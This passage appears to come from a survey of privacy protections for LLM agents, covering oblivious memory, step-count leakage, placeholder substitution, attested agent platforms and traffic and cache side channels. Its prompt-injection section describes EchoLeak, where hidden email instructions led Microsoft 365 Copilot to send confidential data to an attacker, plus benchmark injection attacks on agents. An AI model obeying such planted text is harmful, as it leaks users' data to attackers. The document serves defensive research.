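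The proof first shows that any two questions produce the same sequence of visible events: three messages of fixed size to the other enclaves, a batch of 200 ORAM reads and a batch of ten. Adding an item always produces one message and one insertion into each store, with two more messages and two more insertions whenever a summary is due. Maintenance adds no events. The proof then relies on the encryption of the messages and on Compass's proof that ORAM batches of equal size look alike. Finally, it switches the requests from one collection to the other, one at a time, and shows that the attacker can't detect any single switch.

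The permitted leakage is the public settings, whether each request is a question or an upload, and the number and size of the messages. The operator can also see which user is connected. The proof treats each enclave as a sealed box and assumes that the ORAM's local store never overflows. In the three-year replay, the store never held more than 70 blocks.

### How well Opal worked

Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal with about 1,300 questions on a year of synthetic data for one person, made up of 190,000 emails, messages, documents and other items. The enclaves ran on Intel TDX and NVIDIA B200 GPUs in the eastern United States, and the client was in Iowa. Instead of using ORAM, the secure baseline loads the entire encrypted store into the enclave for every request, which gives the same protection from the disk's operator.

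| | Opal | Same pipeline, unencrypted storage | Secure baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 2.32 seconds | 1.48 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Time to add an item | 0.94 seconds | About 0.48 seconds | 8.51 seconds |
| Data read per question, 524,000 entries | 1.71 MiB | – | 4.55 GiB |

The two language-model calls took 1.15 of Opal's 2.32 seconds. The share of questions for which the retrieved chunks contained the answer, as judged by a language model, was 13 percentage points higher with the knowledge graph than with embedding search alone. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Opal reached 60.5%, while Graphiti, an unprotected memory system that follows links freely, reached 56.9%. The accuracy gain was largest for questions about people and dates. The data came from the team's own generator, with people, projects and dates that match the graph's categories, so messier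 real records might benefit less.

Those accuracy figures come from a separate setup on Google's cloud platform. The enclaves ran two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for language and nomic-embed-text for embeddings. Accuracy was lower there, but the graph improved it by a similar amount. Anyone can download these models, so Opal's tests did not involve protecting a model's weights. The hospital's proprietary model would also need its weights protected, and with 70 billion of them it would probably account for more of the answering time.

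Opal's threat model also excludes attacks inside the enclave. *TENNOR* lists three ways in which access patterns can leak from a system with trusted hardware: through the enclave's own memory accesses, through its accesses to encrypted storage outside, and through processor components shared with other programs. Opal's ORAM prevents the second. Kaviani and colleagues argue that current hardware makes the other two much harder to exploit, but they also cite recent attacks on TDX that use timing, interrupts and the processor's cache. The tokeniser attack that Lee and colleagues describe is of this kind, and Opal runs on the same Intel technology. An operator able to carry out that attack could read the prompt, including the question and the ten retrieved chunks, as it enters the language model, however well Opal hides its disk accesses. OTRO's tokeniser could run inside the language-model enclave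 without changing anything else in Opal's design, because its extra memory accesses never leave that enclave's machine.

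## What changes when the model acts in many steps and calls outside tools?

Opal can make all questions look alike because it answers each one in a single pass, with the same number of reads. The hospital's assistant instead chooses each step after reading the results of the last one. It also sends patient data to companies that have to read it, and it may retrieve text that someone wrote to mislead it. Encrypting every search and model call doesn't solve any of these problems.

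### What the number of steps gives away

If a physician asks only for a patient's latest INR, the assistant searches the records twice and answers. The question about fluconazole takes six steps. An observer who can't decrypt anything but sees which machines exchange messages could list those steps as records, records, library, interaction checker, library, laboratory. From this sequence, the observer could guess that the physician is checking a prescription and has ordered a test.

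Forough and colleagues list what an operator can still learn, including which tool an agent called, how many rounds a task took and how often the agent searched. *A Large-Scale Benchmark* (2026) uses 2,838 recorded runs by groups of agents to measure how well an observer can infer the agents' task from encrypted traffic.

A program can hide the number of steps by always taking the same number. With a budget of six, the INR question needs four dummy steps after the two real ones. The steps must also look the same from outside, so each one searches both collections, adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt and gets a reply of fixed length. With the running example's figures, the padding costs this much:

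| | Two steps, no padding | Padded to six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 2 | 6 |
| Prompt tokens sent, all calls together | 8,000 | 48,000 |
| Tokens to process if the host keeps the KV cache | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| KV cache at the end | 1.6 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Traffic for record chunks through ORAM, each way | 2.7 MB | 8.2 MB |
| Private searches of the library | None | 6, about 5.4 MB |

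The hospital's computer can show the physician the answer after the second step and let the dummy steps keep running. But the next question has to wait until they finish, or its arrival would reveal that the task was short.

A task that needs a seventh step must either stop without an answer or start another block of six, which the observer will notice. Offering a few different budgets wastes less. With budgets of two, six and twelve steps, each task reveals at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, but ten related tasks could reveal almost 16 bits.

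Dummy steps also work only for searches, because a dummy order for a blood test is a real order unless the laboratory agrees to discard it. The hospital could send its tool calls through a relay run by another company, but the relay would learn which tools the assistant uses.

### Tools that have to read the data

The laboratory in step 6 needs the patient's name and date of birth to draw blood from the right person. Encryption can hide them from everyone except the laboratory. Once the laboratory has the data, only access rules and its own policies govern what happens to it, as Forough and colleagues point out.

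The hospital has more choice in step 4. The interaction checker needs the drug names but not the patient's identity, and "reduced kidney function" may do as well as the exact laboratory value. The hospital may not have to send anything readable. Much of an interaction checker is a table of drug pairs, about 12.5 million for 5,000 drugs, which the assistant could search with private information retrieval (PIR). It could fetch the row for fluconazole and warfarin, then adjust for dose and age on the hospital's computer. Alternatively, the company could supply its program to run inside an attested machine, but both options require the company's cooperation.

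An agent's action can reveal a secret that isn't in the user's request. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction and proposes an appointment to suit it. The cloud host sees a memory access, and the booking service sees the chosen time. If the two companies pool their records, they may learn more than either could alone.

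### Replacing private values with placeholders

A hospital can also keep names and record numbers away from the model, which rarely needs them to reason. The simplest method is to replace them with placeholders before the prompt leaves the hospital. This can fail in an agent, because a tool may need the real value and may then return it in a result that goes into the next prompt.

*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called Trustworthy Virtual Memory. A program on the user's side keeps a list of placeholders and the values they stand for. If the patient's record number becomes h7, the remote model can write the request lookup(patient = h7). The local program puts the real number back, runs the lookup, and replaces private values in the result with placeholders before the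 model sees it. In step 6, the hospital's program would fill in the name and date of birth, so the laboratory would learn them but the model company wouldn't.

Li and colleagues tested two versions with two remote models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5. One version replaces every field that contains something private, and the other uses a small local model to replace only the private part of the field. In the health test, the remote model wrote queries on de-identified intensive-care records. In the shopping test, it wrote product searches based on past ones. The first number in each cell is the share of trials in which a private value reached the remote model, and the second is the share in which the agent's action ran successfully.

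| Method | Health, DeepSeek | Health, MiniMax | Shopping, DeepSeek | Shopping, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.5% / 97.8% | 78.5% / 94.5% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |
| Placeholders, never restored | 0.3% / 59.3% | 0% / 44.8% | 6.0% / 100% | 22.7% / 100% |
| Whole fields, restored locally | 0.3% / 61.7% | 0% / 46.7% | 0.7% / 100% | 0.7% / 99.3% |
| Private parts only, restored locally | 1.0% / 92.3% | 0.5% / 87.5% | 7.1% / 100% | 12.0% / 99.8% |

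Replacing whole fields removes structure that the model needs to write a working query. Replacing only the private parts raised the share of correct answers on the health test from 52.3% to 84.2% with DeepSeek and from 6.2% to 76.8% with MiniMax. But it also let more private information through on the shopping test, where the small model had to find private search terms in more varied text.

The leak rates count only exact or nearly exact copies of values on a list. A prompt about a 71-year-old on warfarin with failing kidneys could still identify a patient in a small town. The placeholders also show how many different people a task involves and when the same person comes up again. The model company would still read the whole medical question, so the hospital would also need secure inference to hide it.

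### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions it finds in a document. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attacker could steal data through an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. The attacker only had to send the employee an email with instructions hidden in normal-looking business text. According to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. It put confidential information into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send it to the attacker's server.

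The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published the details on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case in which prompt injection could extract real data from a production system. There is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer.

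The attack would still have worked if Copilot had run entirely inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and searched only encrypted files, because Copilot was allowed to read the data and sent it out in an ordinary answer. The hospital's assistant could encounter similar poisoned text in a patient's letter or a passage from the library. A valid signature on the passage shows only that it came from the library. Private information retrieval (PIR) also makes the clean-up harder, because a library that discovers a poisoned passage can't tell which hospitals fetched it.

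The way agents connect to tools adds to the risk. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for these connections. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of 847 attack scenarios in which prompt injection succeeded 23% to 41% more often with MCP than with comparable connections. MCP lets a tool server claim any capability, and it mixes the outputs of all connected servers in one prompt without marking where each came from.

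### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

An agent platform can limit what a misled model can do. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines such limits with confidential hardware.

Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. Starting an agent this way takes about 0.1 seconds, and the agents together need about a tenth of the memory they would need under the obvious design, which gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. That design is a poor fit for applications that start agents on demand, because each machine took about 18 seconds to boot in the Omega paper's measurements and AMD's technology allows only about 500 of them on one server.

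Agents that share a machine must not be able to read one another's data. Omega uses AMD's privilege levels, which let the hardware stop software from accessing the memory of more privileged software. A small monitor runs at the highest level and sets the permissions for all other software. Below it run the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their requests, and the software that controls the disk, the GPU and the network. The agents and the model run at the lowest level. Each agent has its own memory and can reach the network only through the orchestrator.

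#### Attesting only what changed

A user needs evidence about the hardware, the platform, the model, the agent's code and the answer. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Repeating all of these measurements at each of the hospital's six steps would take more than two and a half minutes.

Omega uses differential attestation to avoid the repetition:

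1. The user attests the platform once and agrees on an encryption key with Omega. The processor's report includes a hash of the GPU's report, which ties the two together.
2. Omega measures the agent's code, the model and the policy once and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. For each task, the user sends a new random number, or nonce, with the request. Omega measures only the request, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored hashes in a new report.

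The team checked this protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system computed the result for that request. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, so an operator with a stolen processor key, like those researchers extracted in TEE.fail, could still forge the reports.

#### Checking every tool call

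Before an agent's request reaches a tool or another agent, the orchestrator compares it with a written policy. The hospital's policy might allow the interaction checker to receive drug names and doses but no free text, permit one laboratory order per task, and require the physician to confirm that order. The model can't change or bypass these rules. If a request breaks a rule, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. A check takes about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model call takes.

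Omega also keeps a log of every launch, model call, tool call and policy decision. It encrypts each entry and numbers it with a counter that only increases, so an operator can't change an entry or restore an older log unnoticed. The user gets the relevant part of the log with the answer.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with attacks based on MCPSecBench, a set of security tests for agents that use MCP. The attacks were attempts to send data out, repeat a purchase, open forbidden files, use privileged tools or change a payment. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and no policy, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the type of attack. With the policies, none succeeded, although stopping the changed payments relied on the user refusing to confirm them.

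The result shows that Omega enforces its rules, but the team wrote the rules with these attacks in mind. A hospital would have to anticipate attacks it hasn't seen. For example, a rule that allows free text in a laboratory order also allows the model to put a diagnosis in that text if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

A model can still fail at its task even when an attack is blocked. The model made the right tool call in 99% of cases without malicious text, 71.2% with it, and 81% with both malicious text and the policy. For a smaller model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%.

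#### What the Omega prototype left out

Omega's threat model excludes physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks. The team also ran its experiments on a prototype that lacked the separation between privilege levels. They estimated from a separate measurement that this separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about speed and policies, but they don't test whether a hijacked agent could read a neighbouring agent's memory.

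Each step took 5% to 20% less time than with one confidential machine per agent, but on average 36% longer than with ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU.

### Passing work to another company's agent

Suppose the hospital's assistant hands the blood test to the laboratory's agent, which asks a courier company's agent to collect the sample. The hospital can attest the laboratory's agent, and the laboratory can attest the courier's. Forough and colleagues note that current attestation was designed for one party checking one machine, and that nobody has published a complete method for such chains. To trust the result, the hospital would need evidence that

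- each agent runs approved software on genuine hardware,
- each company really handed over the task that the next one carried out,
- no agent gained more authority than the one before it had,
- the result came from the agent that claims it, and
- all this evidence is recent.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the software hosting an agent signs a hash of everything the agent releases. The signature also covers an expiry time and a random number, so a recipient can detect altered, expired or repeated messages. When a hospital hands a task to a laboratory, both sign the handover. In simpler designs only the laboratory signs, so a thief with its key could claim that the hospital had asked for the patient's whole file. Under Liu and Yu's design that claim fails because the hospital's signature is missing, though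 no design prevents the forgery if the thief has both keys.

Evidence that proves who sent a message doesn't prove that the message is harmless, so it doesn't prevent prompt injection. In a test with two agents and a local language model, this evidence raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. *HDP* (2026) makes each new signature cover the whole history of the task, so changing an early step invalidates all later signatures. However, HDP's first version uses one company's key for every signature.

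When two parties deal directly, a nonce stops an operator from reusing an old attestation report. In a chain, the hospital's nonce also has to reach the courier's machine. Otherwise the laboratory might pass on last week's report even though someone has since replaced the courier's software. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness of this kind in an open-source program for checking attestation evidence.

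Even fresh evidence can become outdated before an agent acts on it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes this gap between checking a request and carrying it out. The physician might cancel the test in those few seconds. Short expiry times reduce the gap but don't eliminate it.

Signatures can't show that a request kept its meaning as it passed between agents. "Check whether fluconazole is safe for this patient" could reach the third agent as "order fluconazole" with every signature valid. An audit trail also makes it impossible to hide the number of steps from anyone who can read it, since it lists each step and who took it.

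Small leaks can add up along a chain of agents. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) study agents that each hold a secret and pass their output to the next. They prove that if each output reveals at most ε about its own agent's secret, the output of the last of N agents reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε about all the secrets, or 63ε for six agents. That limit is probably too pessimistic. If the secrets and all other inputs are independent of one another, an agent can't pass on more about earlier secrets than it received, so six agents reveal at most 6ε. But the hospital's steps all concern the same patient, so neither calculation applies directly.

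### Encrypting data against the agents themselves

An agent can leak data by mistake, without any attacker. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the language model as if an adversary controlled everything it writes, and puts the protection in ordinary software around the model.

Every database entry has a tag specifying who may read it. When an agent fetches an entry, the software encrypts it for those people before the agent receives it. If the agent confuses two patients with similar names, a physician who isn't allowed to see the second patient's record gets text they can't decrypt. The encrypted entry can also pass through several agents without any of them reading it.

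Some tasks require the agent to calculate with the data, and the result can reveal an input. In one of AgentCrypt's examples, Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks the agent for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either answer, but which one she gets tells her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. AgentCrypt prevents this by letting only people with access to all the inputs decrypt the result. Approved tools, such as one that calculates averages, can have looser rules.

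Across 914 test scenarios, AgentCrypt kept the data private every time, and the agents acted correctly in about 84%. The total counts the same 144 scenarios four times, once for each kind of unintentional error. In the other 338, which include attacks and misdirected messages, the agents acted correctly only about 63% of the time. They failed all 12 scenarios based on real data thefts, but the thefts yielded only encrypted data.

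AgentCrypt's protection depends on someone tagging the data correctly. If a tag is missing, the software stops with an error, but it can't detect a wrong tag. When the agent calculates with the data, it normally works on plaintext, so the model's host can read it. The agent could use homomorphic encryption for these calculations. A hospital could instead run AgentCrypt inside a confidential machine, which would hide the data from the operator while AgentCrypt hides it from the wrong recipients.

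### Agents on the user's own device

If the whole agent ran on a tablet, the hospital wouldn't have to send its prompts to a cloud company. But the companies that supply the model and the tools would then worry that the tablet's owner might try to copy their weights and code.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent security extension to Arm processors to put the agent, the model and each outside application into separate confidential virtual machines on one device. Each company attests its own machine before sending in its secrets. The machines then exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read.

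No commercial chip with this extension was available, so the team imitated it on a small development board. Two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, took at most 5.15% longer than when run as ordinary programs. But the models were tiny. The larger, Llama-3.2-1B, has one billion weights, a seventieth as many as the hospital's model, and still took nearly five minutes to answer a chatbot query without a graphics processor. Abdollahi and colleagues expect much shorter times on modern phones.

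AgenTEE does not cover physical attacks. This is a bigger gap than it would be in a guarded data centre, because the person holding the device is the one the model company distrusts. The laboratory still has to receive the patient's name, and a poisoned document can still mislead the model.

### Is there a complete framework yet?

In May 2026, Forough and colleagues concluded that no broadly established end-to-end framework yet combined these protections for agents. They compared seven systems on nine security goals. One of them, Omega, fully covered five goals, including the integrity of tool calls, and partly covered the other four. None of the seven fully covered fresh evidence or resistance to side channels.

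Newer work fills some of the gaps. Forough and colleagues found that no deployed confidential-computing framework protected an agent's long-term memory. Opal, published a month before their paper, protects that memory but is not yet deployed. Liu and Yu's signatures cover handovers between companies. Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute brings attested agents much closer to everyday use, but Apple built the service for its own devices, and a hospital can't simply install it for its own records and suppliers.

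The parts also don't fit together yet. Omega encrypts its agents' long-term memory but, unlike Opal, doesn't hide when they read it. Trustworthy Virtual Memory assumes the user's computer is safe, and AgentCrypt assumes the machine running its agents is. Omega, AgenTEE, Trustworthy Virtual Memory and AgentCrypt don't hide how many steps a task takes. In their November 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues still warned that the guarantees of separate protections don't combine automatically, and most of the direct evidence they found came from controlled tests of an agent's memory. The finding from May therefore still holds for an agent like the hospital's, which must protect its searches, its model calls and its dealings with outside companies at the same time.

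## What do sizes, timing and shared caches reveal when everything is encrypted?

Even if the hospital protects every search, model call and tool call, anyone who can observe its network traffic can still see the size, number and timing of its messages. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that when TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, encrypts a text, the result is as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. An encrypted "warfarin" is therefore three bytes longer than an encrypted "daily". To hide these patterns, the sender has to add useless bytes or delay messages.

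The observer could be an internet provider, someone on the same Wi-Fi, or the cloud company that owns the machine running the model, even if the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### The prompt and the wait for an answer

The size of the prompt is visible before the model starts processing it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* sent 60 questions of six kinds to ten open models, 100 times each. From the request traffic alone, a classifier identified the kind of question 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The median summary request was 1,388 bytes and the median mathematics question about 78. With only ten questions of each kind, part of this result reflects those particular questions.

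An agent's prompts reveal more because they grow with every step. The hospital's prompt gains 2,000 tokens after a search and 500 after a tool call, so an observer can tell the two apart by the size of the increase, even if a relay hides where the requests went.

Padding a message doesn't hide its length if the model processes only the real tokens. The model reads the whole prompt before it answers, so the time to first token grows with the prompt, although waiting in a queue also adds to it. A program that shares a graphics processor (GPU) with the model may be able to time the work directly. *PAGE404* (2026) describes such an attack on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The attack estimated the token count from the GPU's activity with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used 20 prompts and assumed that the server handles one request at a time, whereas commercial servers usually process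 many together.

### Replies that arrive token by token

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The packet sizes then reveal the lengths of the words. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, found this leak at many companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. They trained a language model to turn a sequence of lengths into plausible sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the attack reconstructed 27% of the replies and revealed the topic of 53%.

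McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, asked the simpler question of whether an observer can tell that a conversation is about one particular topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

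The team's score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Packet sizes mattered more than timing in most cases. For Mistral Large, classifiers scored 100.0% using sizes alone and at most 64.3% using timing alone. The best classifier scored 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

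McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier would find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile, and the team urges caution with it. The published figures imply that the test included roughly 2,300 unrelated questions per model, so one false alarm in the test would mean about four in 10,000 conversations. At 20% recall, that would cut precision from 100% to about 4.5%. The target questions also all ask nearly the same thing, so the replies are probably more alike than replies to questions about, for example, a drug.

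The 2026 benchmark suggests that broader categories leak too. Using only the replies, its classifier identified which of six categories a question belonged to 67.4% of the time, on questions it hadn't seen. It most often confused programming with mathematics, where the replies have a similar structure.

### What an agent's traffic adds

An agent's traffic also contains bursts when a search returns, pauses while a tool works, and sometimes whole files. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. Their classifier correctly identified the kind of activity, out of five, 94.1% of the time and the user's chosen agent 86.7% of the time.

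They then tested whether a person's choice of agents reveals their occupation. A physician who regularly uses a diagnosis agent, for example, would be easy to identify as one. Given three guesses among 12 occupation groups, they picked the right group for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 49 real people and the agents they preferred, the figure was 69.1%.

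In the hospital's case, the exposed link is between its agent program and the model. The 2026 benchmark covers that link for teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. A classifier identified the task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without any features based on size, it was still right 54.0% to 58.7% of the time, because the order and timing of the calls differ between tasks. Padding alone would therefore not hide what the agents are doing. Traffic from a single agent in the team was enough to identify the task 66.5% to 78.0% of the time.

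Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised differently from those it was tested on. All the agents also used the same small model on a local server, so the test lacked the noise of a real network.

### Fast replies from someone else's cache

A server can keep the KV cache of one prompt and reuse it for a later prompt that begins with the same tokens. It then skips processing those tokens again, so the first output token arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

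In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They timed prompts of 5,000 random letters, some of which began with the same letters as a prompt that another account had just sent. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI, this sharing affected an embedding model, while GPT-4o mini shared caches only within one organisation.

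The audit showed that the leak existed but didn't recover anyone's prompt. Other researchers have recovered prompts, and *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for three earlier attacks on shared caches. The attacker has to know or guess how the secret prompt begins, then try many possible continuations, because each reply reveals only a little. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how a busy server makes the timing harder to read.

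The simplest defence is a separate cache for each customer. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that defences of this kind made the median wait for the first token about 45% longer with a 14-billion-weight model under moderate load. The hospital would lose much less. Its six prompts total 42,000 tokens, but with its own cache the model has to read only about 10,000. Sharing with other customers could save at most the first 1,000, since everything after that follows a patient's records.

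Yan and Zhang propose Mirage, a system that keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations people have tried after a sensitive beginning. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage holds back the whole reply until an uncached one would have started. The GPU works on other requests in the meantime, which gives up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. Three published attacks did little better than guessing against it. However, the first few attempts still get true timings. The delay also happens at the provider's own gateway, so Mirage protects customers from one another but not from an operator who can see behind the gateway.

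### Right and wrong guesses

Many servers speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The server sends correctly guessed tokens together, but sends only a single token when a guess is wrong. Packets are therefore larger for easy passages than for difficult ones, so the pattern of packet sizes depends on the text.

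Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether this pattern identifies a patient's question. They trained a classifier on up to 30 recorded replies to each of 50 questions about diseases, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Temperature, in the table, is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

| Speculation method | How it guesses | Accuracy, temperature 0.3 | Accuracy, temperature 1.0 |
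|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Looks up similar text in a data store | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | Uses a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Reuses sequences of earlier tokens | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Uses the large model's internal values | 77.6% | 24% |

The EAGLE test ran over a real network, with the server more than 1,500 miles from the client. In that test, a rival method that used only the gaps between packets reached 14.4%, which fell to 6.4% when Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server.

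The classifier was trained on the same 50 questions it was tested on, which favours the attacker. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40%. When the classifier was trained only on a general list of common diseases, it predicted a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random picks from the list. Padding each token to the same length didn't solve the problem, because the number of tokens in a packet still varied.

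### Padding, grouping and delay

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra bytes |
| Five tokens per packet (OpenAI's service) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
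| Dummy packets at random moments (OpenAI's service) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most other models, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time and still scored 99%.

Wei and colleagues found that padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced their classifier's accuracy to chance but made the payload 230 times as large. Adding up to 48 random bytes per packet made the payload five to nine times as large. This protected LADE and BiLD, but the classifier still identified 27% to 34% of the questions with REST. Grouping the tokens of 20 rounds added no bytes, but it made the text arrive in large chunks, and the classifier was still 52% accurate for REST.

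Random delays disguise only the timing, and they average out over an agent's many similar requests, as noise added to search queries does. To hide cache hits completely, a server would have to delay them as long as its slowest uncached replies. Yan and Zhang point out that this gives up most of the cache's benefit, since caching can cut the wait by up to 73%.

Sending data at a fixed rate removes both signals. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), a fixed-rate scheme for web browsing called BuFLO needs more than 100% extra bandwidth. When researchers tested nine lower-overhead schemes against newer classifiers, most failed to give the protection claimed for them.

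Fixed-rate sending can use little bandwidth for a streamed reply. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, a token averages 4.5 characters, and each packet carries 100 bytes of headers and formatting besides its text. A 300-token reply takes 6 seconds. The server sends a packet of exactly 180 bytes every 100 milliseconds, which leaves 80 bytes for text. The five tokens written in that time take up about 23 of those bytes, and padding fills the rest.

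| How the server sends the reply | Packets | Bytes | What an observer can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per packet | 300 | 31,350 | The length and timing of every token |
| Five tokens per packet, unpadded | 60 | 7,350 | The length of every group |
| 180 bytes every 100 ms | 60 | 10,800 | How long the model wrote |
| The same, always for 20 seconds | 200 | 36,000 | That the server sent a reply |

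Padding adds 3,450 bytes compared with unpadded groups, but the stream is still only about a third as large as one packet per token, because it has far fewer headers. A token waits 40 milliseconds on average for the next packet and 80 at most. Each packet has room for more than five tokens, so an observer can't see a run of correct guesses in speculative decoding. The server also has to start sending packets as soon as the request arrives, or an observer could still see the time to first token.

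Hiding the length of the reply adds the most overhead. The last row adds 25,200 bytes and keeps the connection busy for 14 seconds after the text has ended. The physician can read the answer after 6 seconds, but an agent would have to wait the full 20 seconds at each of its six calls, or two minutes in total. Without padding, the model would take 11 seconds to write five short requests of 50 tokens and one 300-token answer. Because the agent doesn't need to receive its intermediate replies word by word, the server could return each of the five as a single padded message after exactly 2 seconds, which adds only 5 seconds to the task.

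### Which designs have which leaks

A model in a TEE runs much as it would elsewhere, so these channels remain unless the software inside closes them. Forough and colleagues list leakage during token-by-token generation among the open problems for confidential agents. Homomorphic encryption (HE) and secure multi-party computation (MPC) close several of the channels because the servers do the same arithmetic whatever the text is.

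| Channel | Model in a TEE | Model under HE or MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Visible | Visible; under HE, rounded up to whole ciphertexts |
| Time to first token | Depends on length, queue and cache | Depends on length and queue |
| Size of each streamed token | Visible without padding | Hidden, since every encrypted token has the same size |
| Number of tokens in the reply | Visible | Visible, unless the servers always produce the same number |
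| Another customer's KV cache | Visible if customers share it | No leak, since each customer's cache has its own key or shares |
| Speculative decoding | Visible in packet sizes | Visible only if the protocol reveals which guesses were right |

At common HE settings, one ciphertext covers eight tokens of Llama-3-8B, so an observer learns the prompt's length to within eight tokens. The servers can't detect when an encrypted reply has ended, so either the client tells them to stop, which reveals the reply's length, or they run to a fixed limit.

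The leaks through the shared cache and GPU timing in *PAGE404* depend on customers sharing equipment. A hospital that rents a GPU for itself avoids both, but its prompts and replies still cross a network.

### What providers changed

After Weiss and colleagues reported the first leak, Cloudflare immediately began padding replies from its Workers AI service for all customers. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never replied. Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that OpenAI added a field of random text to each piece of a streamed reply, Microsoft copied the idea, and Mistral did something similar. OpenAI's developer page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes this padding as on by default. Developers who trust their network can switch it off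 to save bandwidth, but that would be a mistake for the hospital.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service no longer practical, although the classifier still scored 92.9% with padding. The earlier tests support that judgement. Even without padding, the classifier's projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3% for GPT-4o mini on the same service, where it scored 93.4% in the main comparison. But the classifiers improved with more data, and the team did not test agents or conversations with several turns.

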